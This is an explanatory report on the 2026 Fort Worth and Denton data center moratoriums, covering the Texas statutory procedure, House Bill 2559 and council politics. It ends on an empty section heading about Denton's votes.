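# The Fort Worth and Denton data center moratoriums of 2026

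## What did Fort Worth and Denton decide, and what can a Texas city control?

In 2026 the city councils of Fort Worth and Denton, in North Texas, each considered a 90-day moratorium on new data centers, the buildings that house the computer servers that run the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). Such a moratorium is an ordinance that temporarily stops a city from accepting, processing or approving applications for one type of development. It does not affect existing buildings. As of early December 2026, Denton has a moratorium, while Fort Worth's council has started the legal process for one but cannot vote on adopting it before February 2027.

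### The votes

Denton's council acted first. On August 4 it voted 4-3 to tell city staff to proceed with a possible moratorium and with amendments to the city's development code, according to KERA News' *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council weighs stricter development rules* (2026). This instruction changed nothing for developers. Texas law requires a city to complete a series of notices, hearings and readings before it can adopt a moratorium (the moratorium process), and Denton spent the autumn on them. The first of its two public hearings was on September 22, according to McPhate's *Denton holds first hearing on a data center moratorium* (2026).

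On August 11, a week after Denton's vote, Fort Worth's council voted unanimously to start the moratorium process. Two more measures passed that evening, both 10-1, according to KERA News' *Data center moratorium takes first steps*. One set new requirements for data center applications. The other created the Data Center and Infrastructure Commission (the Fort Worth commission), which advises the council but cannot approve projects or make rules. The commission studied the subject and gave the council its recommendations on November 10, the same day the council held its first public hearing on the moratorium.

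Denton's council voted 6-0 on December 1 to adopt a 90-day moratorium. The vote count comes from KERA's report of the meeting, as quoted in the local newsletter Isom's Morning Coffee (2026), *IMC NORTH TEXAS REPORT, 12-3-26*. The moratorium runs until the beginning of March 2027, when the council can renew it for another 90 days.

Fort Worth still has two meetings to go. The City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers* page lists the second hearing and first reading of the ordinance on January 12, 2027, and the second reading and adoption vote on February 23. Adoption requires three-fourths of the council, a larger share than Denton's four votes in August. If the ordinance passes, the moratorium lasts until May 24, and an extension could carry it to August 22. All of these dates are tentative. The adoption vote was originally scheduled for February 16, and that date still appears further down the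 page.

Fort Worth had no moratorium in force in August and has none in early December. Anyone who read only the titles of Courier Texas' *Fort Worth unanimously passes data center moratorium* or KLIF's *Fort Worth City Council approves 90-day pause on new data center projects* (2026) would have thought otherwise. But the Courier Texas article reported that the pause would begin early the next year, and the KLIF article described the council as still "considering" it. FOX 4's *Fort Worth advances proposed data center moratorium following late-night public hearing* had an accurate title. Three months later, on the evening of the November hearing, Castillo and Freemon (2026), in *Fort Worth leaders receive data center recommendations that could lead to moratorium*, still described a pause that the city might impose.

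The difference matters because developers can keep filing applications in Fort Worth all winter. Projects that developers have already applied for, or that the city has already approved, are vested, meaning they keep the rules that were in force when the developer filed. Jesica McEachern, an assistant city manager, told the Fort Worth council that neither the pause nor the resulting regulations would apply to projects whose zoning applications were already filed. In August, Caleb Roberts, who directs the environmental group Downwinders at Risk, worried that the long run-up to the pause would give developers a reason to hurry, KERA News reported. Denton's moratorium likewise does not apply to the two data centers that its council had approved earlier.

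### What a data center is, and how much power it takes

A data center is a building, or a campus of several, that houses servers, storage devices and networking equipment, along with the power and cooling systems that keep them running. Data centers handle emails, video streams, medical records and bank payments. Fort Worth has had them since 2000. It now has four, with ten buildings and about 3 million square feet in total, and the largest is a campus of 1.5 million square feet. When McEachern presented the staff's proposals for regulation on June 2, one more was under construction inside the city limits and developers had proposed another four, according to her slides, *Data Center Development Regulations* (McEachern, 2026).

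AI has increased the demand for data centers. To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Once the model is in use, similar chips must compute a new answer to every question a user sends. Each chip can draw a kilowatt or more, about as much as a small space heater, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the building has to remove. Evaporative cooling uses up water as it removes heat, so the operator must keep adding more. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same water and needs far less of it, and both cities have come to favor it.

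Developers and utilities give a data center's size in megawatts (MW) of electric power more often than in square feet. A megawatt is a million watts, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Megawatts measure how fast a building draws electricity at a given moment, not how much it uses over a month. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, estimates that one megawatt is enough for about 250 Texas homes when demand is highest. Over a year, however, a data center drawing one megawatt uses as much electricity as considerably more than 250 homes, because servers run day and night, while homes draw much less on a mild night than on an August afternoon.

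Denton's two projects differ widely in size. QumulusAI has contracted for up to 20 MW for a data center that it assembles from prefabricated modules. Core Scientific, which mined cryptocurrency on its site before turning to AI computing, is close to finishing a data center of up to 391 MW. By ERCOT's measure, that equals the peak demand of roughly 98,000 homes, more than Denton has.

Governor Greg Abbott's office said in early August that ERCOT was considering requests statewide for more than 474 GW of new connections, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The office estimated that data centers accounted for about 90% of the new requests, KERA News reported. Developers will not build all of that, since a company may request power at several sites and then choose one, but even a small fraction would add a great deal of demand.

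### The two cities

Fort Worth is much larger than Denton. It had 918,915 people at the 2020 census, and Census Bureau estimates put it above one million in 2024. Its council has eleven members, the mayor and one from each of ten districts. Denton, a university city less than 40 miles to the north, had 139,869 people at the 2020 census. Its council has seven members, including the mayor. In both cities the council sets policy and a hired city manager runs the staff, which is why much of this story consists of council directions to staff and the presentations that followed.

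The cities also get their electricity differently, and this difference may matter more for data centers. In most of Fort Worth, a private, state-regulated company, Oncor, owns the poles and wires, and customers buy power from competing retailers. The city government has no role in either. Denton owns its electric utility, Denton Municipal Electric (DME), so a data center that wants power there becomes a customer of the city.

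### What the city controls

According to McEachern's slides, Fort Worth can regulate zoning and development, noise, the terms of its own water service, and its own economic incentives.

A city can use zoning to control where data centers are built and how they look from neighboring property. Fort Worth allows them in its light, medium and heavy industrial districts under its general industrial rules, with no standards specific to data centers. A data center must be at least 50 feet from a neighboring lot with a one- or two-family house, and it can be up to 120 feet tall in the medium and heavy districts. A developer who meets those rules can build by right, meaning the council has no say over the individual project.

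A city can require a specific-use permit, which the council grants or refuses for one project at one site. Other Texas cities have already adopted this requirement or stricter zoning rules, none of which expires after 90 days. Denton's staff told their council in August that Lewisville allows data centers only in industrial districts and only with a specific-use permit, that Irving requires a similar conditional-use permit, and that San Marcos no longer permits data centers in any zoning district.

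Fort Worth can regulate noise, but it has so far made little use of that power for data centers. The city's maximum sound levels don't apply in its industrial districts, where data centers go.

The city has more control over water, because a data center on city water is a customer and the utility can set conditions. A developer in Fort Worth must pay for a study of the project's water needs and for any pipes required to serve it, and the size of the meter effectively caps how much water the building can use. On August 11 the council also adopted a policy that requires closed-loop cooling and a wastewater permit for every new data center in the water utility's service area, according to the City of Fort Worth. The policy is already in force and does not depend on the moratorium.

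Fourth, a city can grant or refuse a tax abatement, which is an agreement to forgo part of a project's property tax for some years. Fort Worth judges each request separately. Refusing an abatement does not stop a developer who is willing to build without one.

### What the state controls

The state decides nearly everything about electricity. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) regulates electric utilities and oversees ERCOT, and together they decide whether, when and on what terms a large customer connects to the grid. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, required the PUC to write new connection standards for customers above 75 MW. Fort Worth can neither grant nor refuse a data center's connection to the grid. On August 11, however, the council began requiring developers who apply for city predevelopment or building permits to show that the PUC and ERCOT have approved their connection.

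A state agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), regulates air pollution and issues the permits for backup generators, cooling towers and on-site turbines. Fort Worth's inspectors can visit a site and document what they find, but they refer violations to the TCEQ. In Denton, Core Scientific rents its land from the city, but the state has an enforcement case pending against the company over excessive emissions and a missing federal permit, according to the KERA report that Isom's Morning Coffee quoted.

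The Texas Water Development Board plans for the state's future water supply. A city can set conditions for its own water customers, but it cannot decide how much water the region will have in 2070. Fort Worth buys all of its raw water from a separate body, the Tarrant Regional Water District. The Texas Comptroller administers state tax exemptions, so a city that refuses a project an abatement cannot withdraw its state exemption.

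A moratorium does not expand any of these powers. The City of Fort Worth tells residents that it cannot use a moratorium to regulate matters outside its authority or to prohibit a lawful land use.

### Where the city's powers stop on the map

Most of a city's powers end at the city limits. In the extraterritorial jurisdiction, a belt of land outside those limits, a Texas city has some powers, such as regulating how owners divide land into lots, but it generally cannot zone. Developers have proposed two data centers in Fort Worth's extraterritorial jurisdiction. The new requirement to prove grid approval does not apply there or to projects outside the city limits that use city water.

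In his slides, McEachern uses this to argue that a city that is too strict may push projects just outside its limits. A data center there would draw on the same regional water and power as one inside the city, but the city would have no oversight of the building and collect no tax from it. The argument assumes that developers can find suitable land and water outside the city, which will be true of some sites and not of others.

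Denton's moratorium extends beyond its city limits. Pearce (2026), in *Denton unanimously votes to pause new data center developments*, described it as covering the area within the city limits, but KERA's report adds the territory where the city holds state certificates to provide water and wastewater service, and the area served by Denton Municipal Electric (DME). Fort Worth could not extend a moratorium across an electric service area in the same way, because it has no electric utility of its own.

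## What must a Texas city do before it can pause development?

Denton and Fort Worth are following subchapter E of chapter 212 of the Local Government Code, which the Texas Legislature enacted in 2001 and made much stricter in 2025. A city must publish notice, hold two public hearings, put its reasons in writing, read the ordinance at two meetings and pass it with three-fourths of the council. The waiting periods alone come to 88 days if the first reading takes place on the night of the second hearing: 30 from the notice to the first hearing, 30 more to the second, and 28 between the readings. Before September 2025 a city could finish in little more than a week.

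### What House Bill 2559 changed

State Rep. Jared Patterson, a Frisco Republican who represents part of Denton County, wrote the 2025 amendment, House Bill 2559. The Texas Legislature's final text, *H.B. No. 2559*, prints the deleted passages in brackets, so readers can compare the old and new rules.

Under the old rules, a city published notice four days before a hearing. A temporary moratorium took effect automatically on the fifth business day after the notice, and the city could stop accepting permit applications until the council decided, which it had to do within 12 days of the first hearing. The two readings had to be only four days apart, and the text did not require a special majority.

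The bill abolished the temporary moratorium. This is probably the most important change for data centers, because development now continues until the council's final vote, and a developer who sees the notice in the newspaper has almost three months to file. The bill also lengthened the intervals, added the supermajority requirement, and put the same time limits on every moratorium. Previously, the 180-day maximum and the two-year wait before another moratorium applied only to pauses on commercial property that were not based on a shortage of public facilities.

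According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, prepared for the House committee that handled the bill, Patterson justified it by telling members that the law denied developers due process and transparency because it had different procedures for residential and commercial property. Texas Policy Research's *89th Legislature HB 2559* also supported the bill, arguing that the old law sometimes let cities impose moratoriums with minimal notice. Neither the bill nor the analysis prepared for the committee mentions data centers.

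The House passed Patterson's bill 127-17 on April 29, 2025, the Senate passed it 26-5 on May 19, and it took effect on September 1. Sen. Paul Bettencourt's companion bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1882* (2025), cleared its committee 6-1.

Cities were less pleased with the bill. The Texas Municipal League, which represents them, said its purpose was "to make moratoria harder to adopt and sustain," KERA News reported. *Did the Legislature Pull Cities Out of their Comfort Zone* (Rubin, 2025), a paper for Texas city attorneys, described the bill as adding "several additional hurdles." Whatever its purpose, the bill does make moratoriums harder to adopt and sustain, because a city cannot act during the extra weeks of notice to developers.

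### The grounds and the written findings

A city must justify a moratorium with written findings. The statute contains three grounds: a shortage of essential public facilities, a need for other public facilities, and a need for new development rules. Denton and Fort Worth have mostly discussed the first and third. The Texas Legislature added the last two in 2005 through *H.B. No. 3461*.

A city that cites a shortage of essential public facilities must summarize its evidence that new development would need more than the existing facilities can supply. It must identify which facilities are near, at or over capacity, how much of that capacity it has committed to the development it wants to pause, and how much impact fee revenue (money developers pay toward new infrastructure) it has allocated to addressing the shortage. It must also show that the moratorium covers only the areas where the shortage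 would occur, and only property it has not approved for development because of the shortage.

The Texas Legislature defined essential public facilities as water, sewer and storm drainage facilities and street improvements. The definition does not include electricity, which could matter in Denton, where the council acted because of a shortage of "water, electricity and other resources," according to the KERA report that Isom's Morning Coffee quoted. A shortage of water facilities would qualify, but the power shortage that Denton's staff had warned about in August would not on its own, even though the city owns the electric utility.

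A city can also base a moratorium on **a significant need for other public facilities**. The statute gives police and fire facilities as examples but does not limit the ground to them, so Denton could argue that substations and power lines count. In its findings, the city must show that its existing rules are inadequate, that alternatives to a moratorium are unsatisfactory, and that it has approved a working plan and a schedule for solving the problem.

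A city can justify a moratorium by the need for new rules on commercial development. It must show that its existing ordinances cannot prevent new commercial development from harming public health, safety or welfare. Its findings must identify the harm, the area and types of property that the moratorium covers, and what the new rules are supposed to achieve. The city does not need to provide capacity figures. This ground fits Fort Worth best, since the city describes its moratorium as a pause while it completes its regulations. Denton's staff also told their council that the law allows a moratorium to give a city time to update its development code.

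For all three grounds, a city need only base its findings on "reasonably available information." The law therefore did not require Fort Worth to appoint a commission before acting. Subchapter E also does not require a city to have new rules in place when its moratorium ends, although the City of Fort Worth tells residents that it must have them by then.

Subchapter E applies only to moratoriums on residential and commercial property, and the definition of commercial property excludes land zoned for heavy industrial use. Fort Worth allows data centers in its heavy industrial district, so the subchapter may not govern a pause there. The city could argue that it needs none of these steps in that district. A developer could answer that the city then has no authority under subchapter E to impose the pause. The text does not settle the question, and Fort Worth is putting its whole moratorium through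 the statutory procedure.

### Notice, hearings and readings

The city must publish the time and place of a hearing in a newspaper at least 30 days beforehand. It must also send notice by certified mail to anyone who has formally asked for it within the previous two years. The council then holds two hearings, the second at least 30 days after the first.

The council must begin its final decision by giving the ordinance a first reading within 12 days after the second hearing. If it misses that deadline, it cannot adopt the ordinance. The second reading must come at least 28 days after the first.

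Fort Worth's council must vote within 12 days of the second hearing, then wait at least 28 days before voting again. News accounts have misreported these intervals. In August KERA News reported that the council had to vote 12 days after the *first* hearing and again 28 days later. The deadline did run from the first hearing until House Bill 2559 changed it, so the mistake is understandable. But the schedule in the same article put the first reading nine weeks after the first hearing, which would have missed the reported deadline.

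### The votes needed

On the final reading, the ordinance needs the votes of "at least three-fourths of all members of the governing body," not only of those present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

Three-fourths of Fort Worth's 11 council members is 8.25, so a moratorium there needs nine votes, and any three members can block it by voting no or staying away. Three-fourths of Denton's seven members is 5.25, so a moratorium there needs six votes, and any two members can block it. The law counts absent members in the total. If it counted only those present, a Denton meeting with six members would need five votes instead of six.

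Denton's 6-0 vote on December 1 therefore met the requirement with no votes to spare. The 4-3 vote in August did not need a supermajority because it only gave direction to staff. It would have failed as a vote to adopt under either way of counting, since all seven members took part, so supporters needed two more votes by December.

### The two calendars

| Step | What the statute requires | Denton | Fort Worth |
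|---|---|---|---|
| Council begins the process | No set date | August 18, 2026 | August 11, 2026 |
| First hearing | At least 30 days after notice | September 22 | November 10 |
| Second hearing | At least 30 days after the first | October 27 | January 12, 2027 |
| First reading | Within 12 days after the second hearing | By November 3 | January 12 |
| Final reading and vote | At least 28 days after the first reading | December 1 | February 23 |
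| Expiry | 90th day after adoption | March 1, 2027 | May 24 |
| Expiry if extended | No more than 180 days in total | May 30 | August 22 |

Fort Worth's dates from January onward are tentative. Denton's October 27 hearing date comes from the schedule its staff presented in August. The date for Denton's first reading is the latest possible one, counted back 28 days from the December 1 vote.

Denton formally began its process with a resolution on the August 18 agenda. The resolution set the schedule for notices and hearings on a pause in accepting, processing and approving data center applications (City of Denton, 2026). Denton needed 105 days from August 18 to adoption, 17 more than the minimum. Fort Worth plans to take 196 days from its August 11 vote.

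The state's waiting periods account for less than half of Fort Worth's 196 days. In July the Star-Telegram reported that the council could not vote on a moratorium until December. Mayor Mattie Parker was concerned that this would leave the city without stricter rules for at least five months. In August the council chose an even slower schedule, which gave the Fort Worth commission until November 3 to report and set November 10 as the latest date for the first hearing, according to the City of Fort Worth. Denton held its first hearing seven weeks before that date.

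Fort Worth also left more time between later steps. Its hearings are nine weeks apart, compared with five in Denton, and it plans six weeks between the second hearing and the final vote, while Denton took five. These differences and the seven-week difference at the start account for the 12 weeks between the two adoption dates. After its November hearing, Fort Worth could legally have held the second hearing on December 10 and voted on January 7.

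The law did not require the city to move the final reading from February 16 to February 23 either. The second hearing was originally set for January 5 and the first reading for January 12, but the city has since moved the hearing to the same evening as the reading. Twenty-eight days after January 12 is February 9, so a vote on February 16 would still have been lawful. The city has given no reason on its page for the extra week. The statute sets no latest date for the final reading, so the council could postpone it again.

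### Projects that a moratorium cannot stop

A moratorium does not apply to vested projects. Chapter 245 of the Local Government Code protects projects in progress, and subchapter E bars a city from using a moratorium to stop anyone from filing or processing an application for a protected project. A developer with such a project can therefore keep applying for the permits needed to finish it.

The statute separately bars a city from using a moratorium to refuse or delay processing a zoning application filed before the moratorium takes effect. On Fort Worth's current schedule, a developer could file as late as February 22. The council could still vote against the rezoning. McEachern's assurance that these projects would also be exempt from the new regulations goes further than the moratorium statute. For that exemption, developers would have to rely on chapter 245 or on how the council writes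 the new rules.

A developer with no vested project can ask for a waiver. The developer must either claim a right under a development agreement, which is a contract with the city, or offer to provide the missing public facilities at the landowner's expense. The council must vote within 10 days of receiving the written request, but the law does not require it to grant the waiver. Offering to provide facilities could help a data center company if the problem is a water main it can afford to build, but it would help much less if the city paused development because its rules are out of date, since there would be no missing facility to pay for.

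### Extension and the two-year bar

A moratorium expires on the 90th day after adoption unless the council extends it. To extend it, the city must publish notice at least 15 days ahead, hold another hearing and adopt new written findings. The findings must identify the problem that remains, describe reasonable progress toward solving it, set a definite length for the extension, and summarize evidence that the problem will be solved in that time.

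The statute does not repeat the three-fourths vote or the two readings as requirements for an extension, so its wording appears to allow one by simple majority. In Denton, that would be four votes.

Denton has little room for delay. In August, its staff planned for the council to adopt the moratorium on December 2 and hold an extension hearing in March, with a final end date of May 31. The council adopted it a day earlier, on December 1, so it expires on March 1, or on May 30 at the latest if extended. To extend it, the council would have to publish notice by February 14, then hold its hearing and adopt its findings by March 1. Fort Worth has scheduled a possible extension vote for May 18, six days before its moratorium would expire.

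Under the statute, a city cannot adopt a similar moratorium until two years after the previous one expires, whether or not the council extended it. The City of Fort Worth instead ties this wait to the moratorium's adoption, while the KERA report on Denton says it applies if the council extends the moratorium. Denton could not adopt another data center moratorium before March 1, 2029, or before May 30, 2029, if it extends the current one. For Fort Worth, the dates would be May 24 and August 22, 2029.

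The bar applies to any new moratorium that addresses the same harm, affects the same type of property or covers the same area as the old one, even if the other two differ. Read literally, it would prevent a city that pauses data centers everywhere within its limits from pausing apartment construction there during the next two years, even if the city ran short of sewer capacity.

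## Why did Fort Worth's council vote unanimously to begin a moratorium?

In 2025 Fort Worth's council voted unanimously, twice, to rezone land for a $10 billion data center campus. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to start the moratorium process. Between those votes, residents organized against that campus and a second project, and the city's zoning commission rejected the rules that staff had drafted in response to residents' concerns. A majority of the council then said it needed more time to write better rules. The August vote was also easy for hesitant members to support, because it stopped no project and did not commit anyone to vote for the moratorium itself.

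### Black Mountain and Weston Gardens

The campus site is ranch land in southeast Fort Worth, near the cities of Forest Hill and Everman. The developer, Black Mountain, is a Fort Worth consortium of fossil fuel and mining companies. In January 2025 the council approved the first 142 acres. According to the Star-Telegram, city leaders at the time welcomed the fiscal benefits of data centers and assured residents that the effects on their neighborhoods would be comparatively small. Some neighbors told the council they expected more traffic on residential streets, according to Audacy's *Fort Worth approves plan for data center near Everman and Forest Hill*.

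By September 30, 2025, the council had rezoned more than 300 acres, and Black Mountain wanted another 119 near Weston Gardens, a plant nursery and historic botanical garden on Anglin Drive that hosts events. The nursery's owner, Sue Weston, told the council that the size of the buildings, the noise and the light would hurt the event business and the peace of the gardens, according to Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *City Council approves zoning for data center in southeast Fort Worth* (2025). Other opponents raised concerns about water and electricity. Black Mountain would not say what cooling system the data center might use, because the technology was changing quickly. Its chief executive, Rhett Bennett, estimated that the development would bring the city about $8 million a year in tax revenue and said it would create hundreds of high-paying permanent jobs.

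Chris Nettles, who represents the area on the council, moved to approve the rezoning. He noted that the council had already rezoned the other 300 acres, and he was confident that a floodplain and a wooded area would shield the gardens from noise and block the view. The Dallas Express reported that the motion passed unanimously. After the meeting, Nettles asked, "Is there a great place for a data center?" and said, "I think this one is OK."

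In August 2026, Weston told the council that on the day of the September meeting, its members had said they "would find a way to protect the gardens," and that she would hold them to it. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram article on the meeting does not mention such a promise. The closest thing in it is Nettles' remark about the floodplain and the trees, which described the land but did not commit the council to anything. A council member may have promised more than the newspaper reported.

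Black Mountain asked the city to rezone 80 more acres, but in March 2026 the council postponed the request so that the company could finish a report on how the campus would affect the city's infrastructure, KERA News (2026) reported. Nettles said the council was also waiting for a briefing with information from the power line company Oncor, according to the Star-Telegram. Black Mountain later asked to delay its remaining rezoning requests until December.

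The company also needed the council to approve a site plan for 187 acres that the city had already rezoned. A site plan fixes where the buildings, parking and equipment go. The zoning commission backed the plan on April 8. Residents at that meeting complained that Bennett had not kept a promise to introduce them to the data center's future operator, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. The council was due to vote on May 12, but less than three hours before the meeting the city moved the vote to June 23, according to the Star-Telegram. In June the city moved the vote again, to August, the newspaper reported in *Fort Worth pushes vote to August for $10B data center site plan*. By June, the council expected to vote on new citywide rules for data centers on August 11.

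### Edged and the tax abatement

The second dispute was mainly about money. Edged Data Centers sought a ten-year, 50% tax abatement for a $1.1 billion data center it plans to build near Interstate 20 in the Veale Ranch area of west Fort Worth. It has already had 186 acres there rezoned.

In spring 2026, dozens of speakers urged the council to slow down and look harder at the spread of data centers across the city. Many had come assuming that a tax break for Edged was already settled, but the council postponed the vote during the meeting, according to CBS News' *Community pushback pauses Fort Worth vote on tax break*. The postponement withheld the tax break but left the zoning in place, so Edged could still build if it paid the full tax.

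City staff were also becoming more cautious. They asked another landowner in west Fort Worth, who wanted 184 acres rezoned for industry and apartments, to give up the option of a data center there, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth asks landowner to remove data center use from zoning request*. The newspaper linked the request to growing concern among residents. By July, opponents had formed at least two groups, DFW Communities Over Data Centers and the 2871 Community Coalition.

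### The zoning commission's vote

The staff proposals that McEachern presented on June 2 covered zoning, noise, water and economic incentives. The city held an open house on June 30 and ran a survey that had drawn more than 900 responses by July 8. The zoning proposals went that day to the zoning commission, which advises the council and is separate from the Data Center and Infrastructure Commission.

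The draft would have given Fort Worth its first zoning standards written for data centers. It would have banned cryptocurrency mining and required 250 feet between a data center building and the property line of nearby homes, up from the current 50 feet. After more than two hours of discussion, the commissioners voted 7-4 to recommend that the council reject it.

The Fort Worth Zoning Commission voted against the draft data center restrictions, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported, but most of those who voted to reject the draft wanted stricter rules and more time to study them, according to KERA News. Commissioners objected to the 250-foot distance and to language that would have allowed data centers in all of the city's industrial districts. Jacob Wurman complained about the pace, saying the commission had spent four months on amendments for the Stockyards, the city's historic cattle-market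 district, "and we're going to do this in five minutes."

More than 20 residents spoke, and most disagreed with the city's timetable. The commission normally gives an item's opponents seven minutes in total, but that day it set no time limit. Krista Erbe, who belongs to a group fighting the west Fort Worth project, argued that best practices for regulating data centers were changing rapidly. She and Ambika Sharma, another speaker, wanted a moratorium. Both later became voting members of the Fort Worth commission.

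The zoning commissioners considered postponing their decision but voted the draft down instead. According to the City of Fort Worth, they supported stronger regulations but could not agree on amendments. The council could still adopt the draft, since the commission only makes recommendations. But any member who voted for it would have been supporting rules that the residents in the room and most of the zoning commissioners had called inadequate.

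### The July letter

The next day, July 9, five council members publicly called for a moratorium. They were Mayor Pro Tem Carlos Flores, Mia Hall, Chris Nettles, Elizabeth Beck and Jeanette Martinez. Nettles had moved to approve the Black Mountain rezoning nine months earlier.

In their letter, the five council members conceded that data centers bring economic benefits and support healthcare, finance, cloud computing and AI, according to Mantas in *5 Fort Worth City Council members call for data center moratorium*. They also described concerns about water, energy, noise and the long-term effects on surrounding neighborhoods as legitimate. They wanted time to do research and talk with the people affected, so that the eventual rules would "thoughtfully balance economic opportunity with the protection of our residents."

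The proposal had five supporters on the eleven-member council, one short of a majority. Michael Crain became the sixth when he confirmed his support after the letter came out, according to KERA News' *Majority of Fort Worth council members call for data center moratorium*. Deborah Peoples became the seventh when she endorsed the proposal on social media the same afternoon. Three of the seven represent districts where developers have proposed data centers: Crain (District 3, which includes the Edged site), Hall (District 6) and Nettles (District 8).

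The supporters had different goals. Beck saw the moratorium as a way to get better rules. "The end goal is regulation, not moratorium," she told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (*Fort Worth to consider starting lengthy data center moratorium process*, 2026), and she suggested following the process the city had used to write its gas well drilling ordinance. Beck, an attorney, accepted that a developer might sue the city over a moratorium, but she thought the risk was worth taking for residents who had clearly asked for protection.

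Crain was more reserved. He was open to a "short" moratorium if the city needed one to finish its work, but he wanted Fort Worth to keep benefiting from the property taxes that data centers pay. He also worried that if the city did not act, the Texas Legislature might limit local control further, as it had done in other areas. A moratorium could just as easily draw the Legislature's attention, so this concern supports new rules more clearly than it supports a pause.

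### The rules that came off the agenda

Within days of the letter, City Manager Jay Chapa removed the proposed zoning, noise and incentive rules from the August 11 agenda. The council would instead vote on starting the moratorium process. The water rules stayed on the agenda.

Beck described the moratorium and the new rules as parallel tracks. State law would not have prevented the council from adopting the staff's draft in August and strengthening it later, with or without a moratorium. By taking the draft off the agenda, the city gave up a 250-foot distance that it might have had within weeks and kept the 50-foot distance for at least the rest of the year. Supporters of the pause, which Beck described as "right over rushed," thought better rules were worth the delay.

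On July 9, Mayor Mattie Parker had voiced concern about this delay. Sharma, who supported the moratorium, also thought the city was losing time. She called for a special meeting in July to start the process sooner, but the council did not hold one.

### What moved the other four

Crain told KERA News that he had not been asked to sign the letter, and neither had Parker, Chris Jamieson, Macy Hill or Charlie Lauersdorf. Crain had since come out in support of a moratorium, but the other four had not publicly backed one by the end of July 9. The August vote was still unanimous.

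KERA News and Courier Texas reported on the August 11 meeting without quoting any of the four, so the members' reasons can only be inferred. Parker's only stated objection was the gap in regulation. She softened her tone on July 13, saying she looked forward to working with her colleagues "to find the right solution." The measures before the council on August 11 closed part of the gap, because the water policy and a new application requirement took effect at once, months before any moratorium could. They did not address noise or distance from homes.

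The vote count probably mattered as well. Seven members already supported the proposal, which needed six votes, so the other four could not have stopped it by voting no. A member who voted yes could still vote no in February, when any three members can block the ordinance. The chamber was also full of residents who wanted the pause.

### August 11

Residents packed the council chamber and testified for hours, and supporters of the moratorium gathered outside City Hall. Much of the testimony criticized the council. Kent DeCardenas said its members should have begun studying a pause months earlier and reminded them that the zoning commission had already found fault with the staff's approach. Caleb Roberts of Downwinders at Risk told Courier Texas that the council had taken too long to get involved but that he was glad it was now taking notes.

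Some speakers were already concerned about the rules that would follow the moratorium. Gary Hogan, who opposes the Edged project, doubted that any council member would want a data center 200 feet from home. "So why impose it on other neighborhoods?" he asked. The draft that the zoning commission rejected had set the distance at 250 feet for buildings and 300 feet for outdoor equipment. Another resident, Lauren Ivy Chiong, thought the proposed advisory commission would have too little time. It had until November 3 to report, and it later held its six meetings within eight weeks.

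State Rep. Vikki Goodwin, an Austin Democrat who was running for lieutenant governor, told the council that a Fort Worth moratorium would "send a signal" to the Legislature. She wanted the state to require data centers to disclose their energy and water use, and to stop companies from passing the cost of new power lines and water supply on to households. A city has little control over the cost of power lines, so on that issue Fort Worth could only send a signal.

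Before the vote Beck told the audience that council members were not their enemy. "If it impacts you, it impacts me," she said. The council then took three votes on data centers:

| Measure | Vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start the process for a 90-day moratorium | Unanimous | Sets hearings and readings in motion; stops no applications |
| Require proof that the PUC and ERCOT have approved a grid connection | 10-1 | Applies to predevelopment and building permit applications received after August 11 |
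| Create the Data Center and Infrastructure Commission | 10-1 | Advises the council and has no power to decide |

The city adopted the application requirement to comply with a directive from Governor Greg Abbott, who had ordered state regulators to audit data centers. KERA News and Courier Texas both reported the 10-1 votes without naming who voted no or explaining why, so it is unclear whether the same member dissented both times. Of the three measures, only the application requirement, which passed 10-1, changed anything for developers that night.

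KERA News also reported, citing city documents, that the moratorium process "halts decision-making" on rezoning and permit applications. But the process would not halt decisions until the council adopted a moratorium, and the council made a major decision on a data center two weeks later.

### Black Mountain again

On August 25 the council approved Black Mountain's site plan (Lopez, *Fort Worth OKs $10B data center site plan with more green space*, 2026; Govly, *City Council Day Meeting*, 2026). Opponents raised concerns about water, power, noise and health, and questioned whether the stormwater and vibration studies were adequate. Many asked the council to wait for the new commission's report. Sharma argued that if the city was going to pay for expert advice, it should wait to hear it, according to CRE Daily's *Fort Worth Data Center Plan From Black Mountain Wins OK*.

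The council attached a condition that the data center be at least 300 feet from homes, up from 150 feet in the earlier plan. Bennett said this buffer had been key to winning the council's support. The condition may not have moved the buildings much, because the plan already placed them about 300 feet back, according to Govly. If so, its main effect is to prevent Black Mountain from moving them closer later without coming back to the council.

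Published figures for the campus's size differ. CRE Daily, citing the real estate publication Bisnow, put it at just over 1 million square feet in four buildings up to 70 feet tall, reduced from 3 million square feet in 18 buildings after residents objected. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram had earlier reported 2.2 million square feet in four 68-foot buildings. The figures would be consistent if the smaller one measures the buildings' footprint and the larger one counts two floors, but neither article confirms this. Black Mountain had already cut the number of buildings to four by May, when the council first postponed the vote, so the summer's delays did not cause that reduction.

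The moratorium would not have stopped this project even if it had been in force, because it exempts projects with zoning applications already on file. The same exemption should cover the rezoning requests that Black Mountain put off until December. The council can still refuse those requests, but only on their merits.

The 300-foot condition protects homes, but Weston Gardens is a business, and Courier Texas reported that the data center would be within 300 feet of it. Unless the site plan contains another safeguard, Sue Weston does not have the protection she says the council promised her.

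### The November hearing

The Fort Worth commission delivered its final report to the council on November 10, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *Data center commission delivers recommendations to City Council* (2026). The council held its first public hearing on the moratorium that evening. The recommendations and the moratorium are legally separate, so the council can adopt either without the other.

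The commission's report left the council closer to the staff's June draft than might have been expected from the summer's arguments. According to the City of Fort Worth, eight of the commission's 19 recommendations continue what the city already does, five build on the staff's proposals and six are new. One of the five endorses the staff's June 2 standards for protecting nearby residential areas. Another would increase the required distance from homes to 350 feet, and more for taller buildings, which addresses one of the zoning commissioners' main objections. The Black Mountain condition requires only 300 feet.

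The recommendations have no force until the council turns them into rules, and the moratorium still needs nine votes on February 23. Seven members supported a pause in July, though Crain supported only a brief one. Even if all seven vote yes, the ordinance will also need the votes of two of Parker, Jamieson, Hill and Lauersdorf.

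## Why did Denton's council split in August and agree in December?

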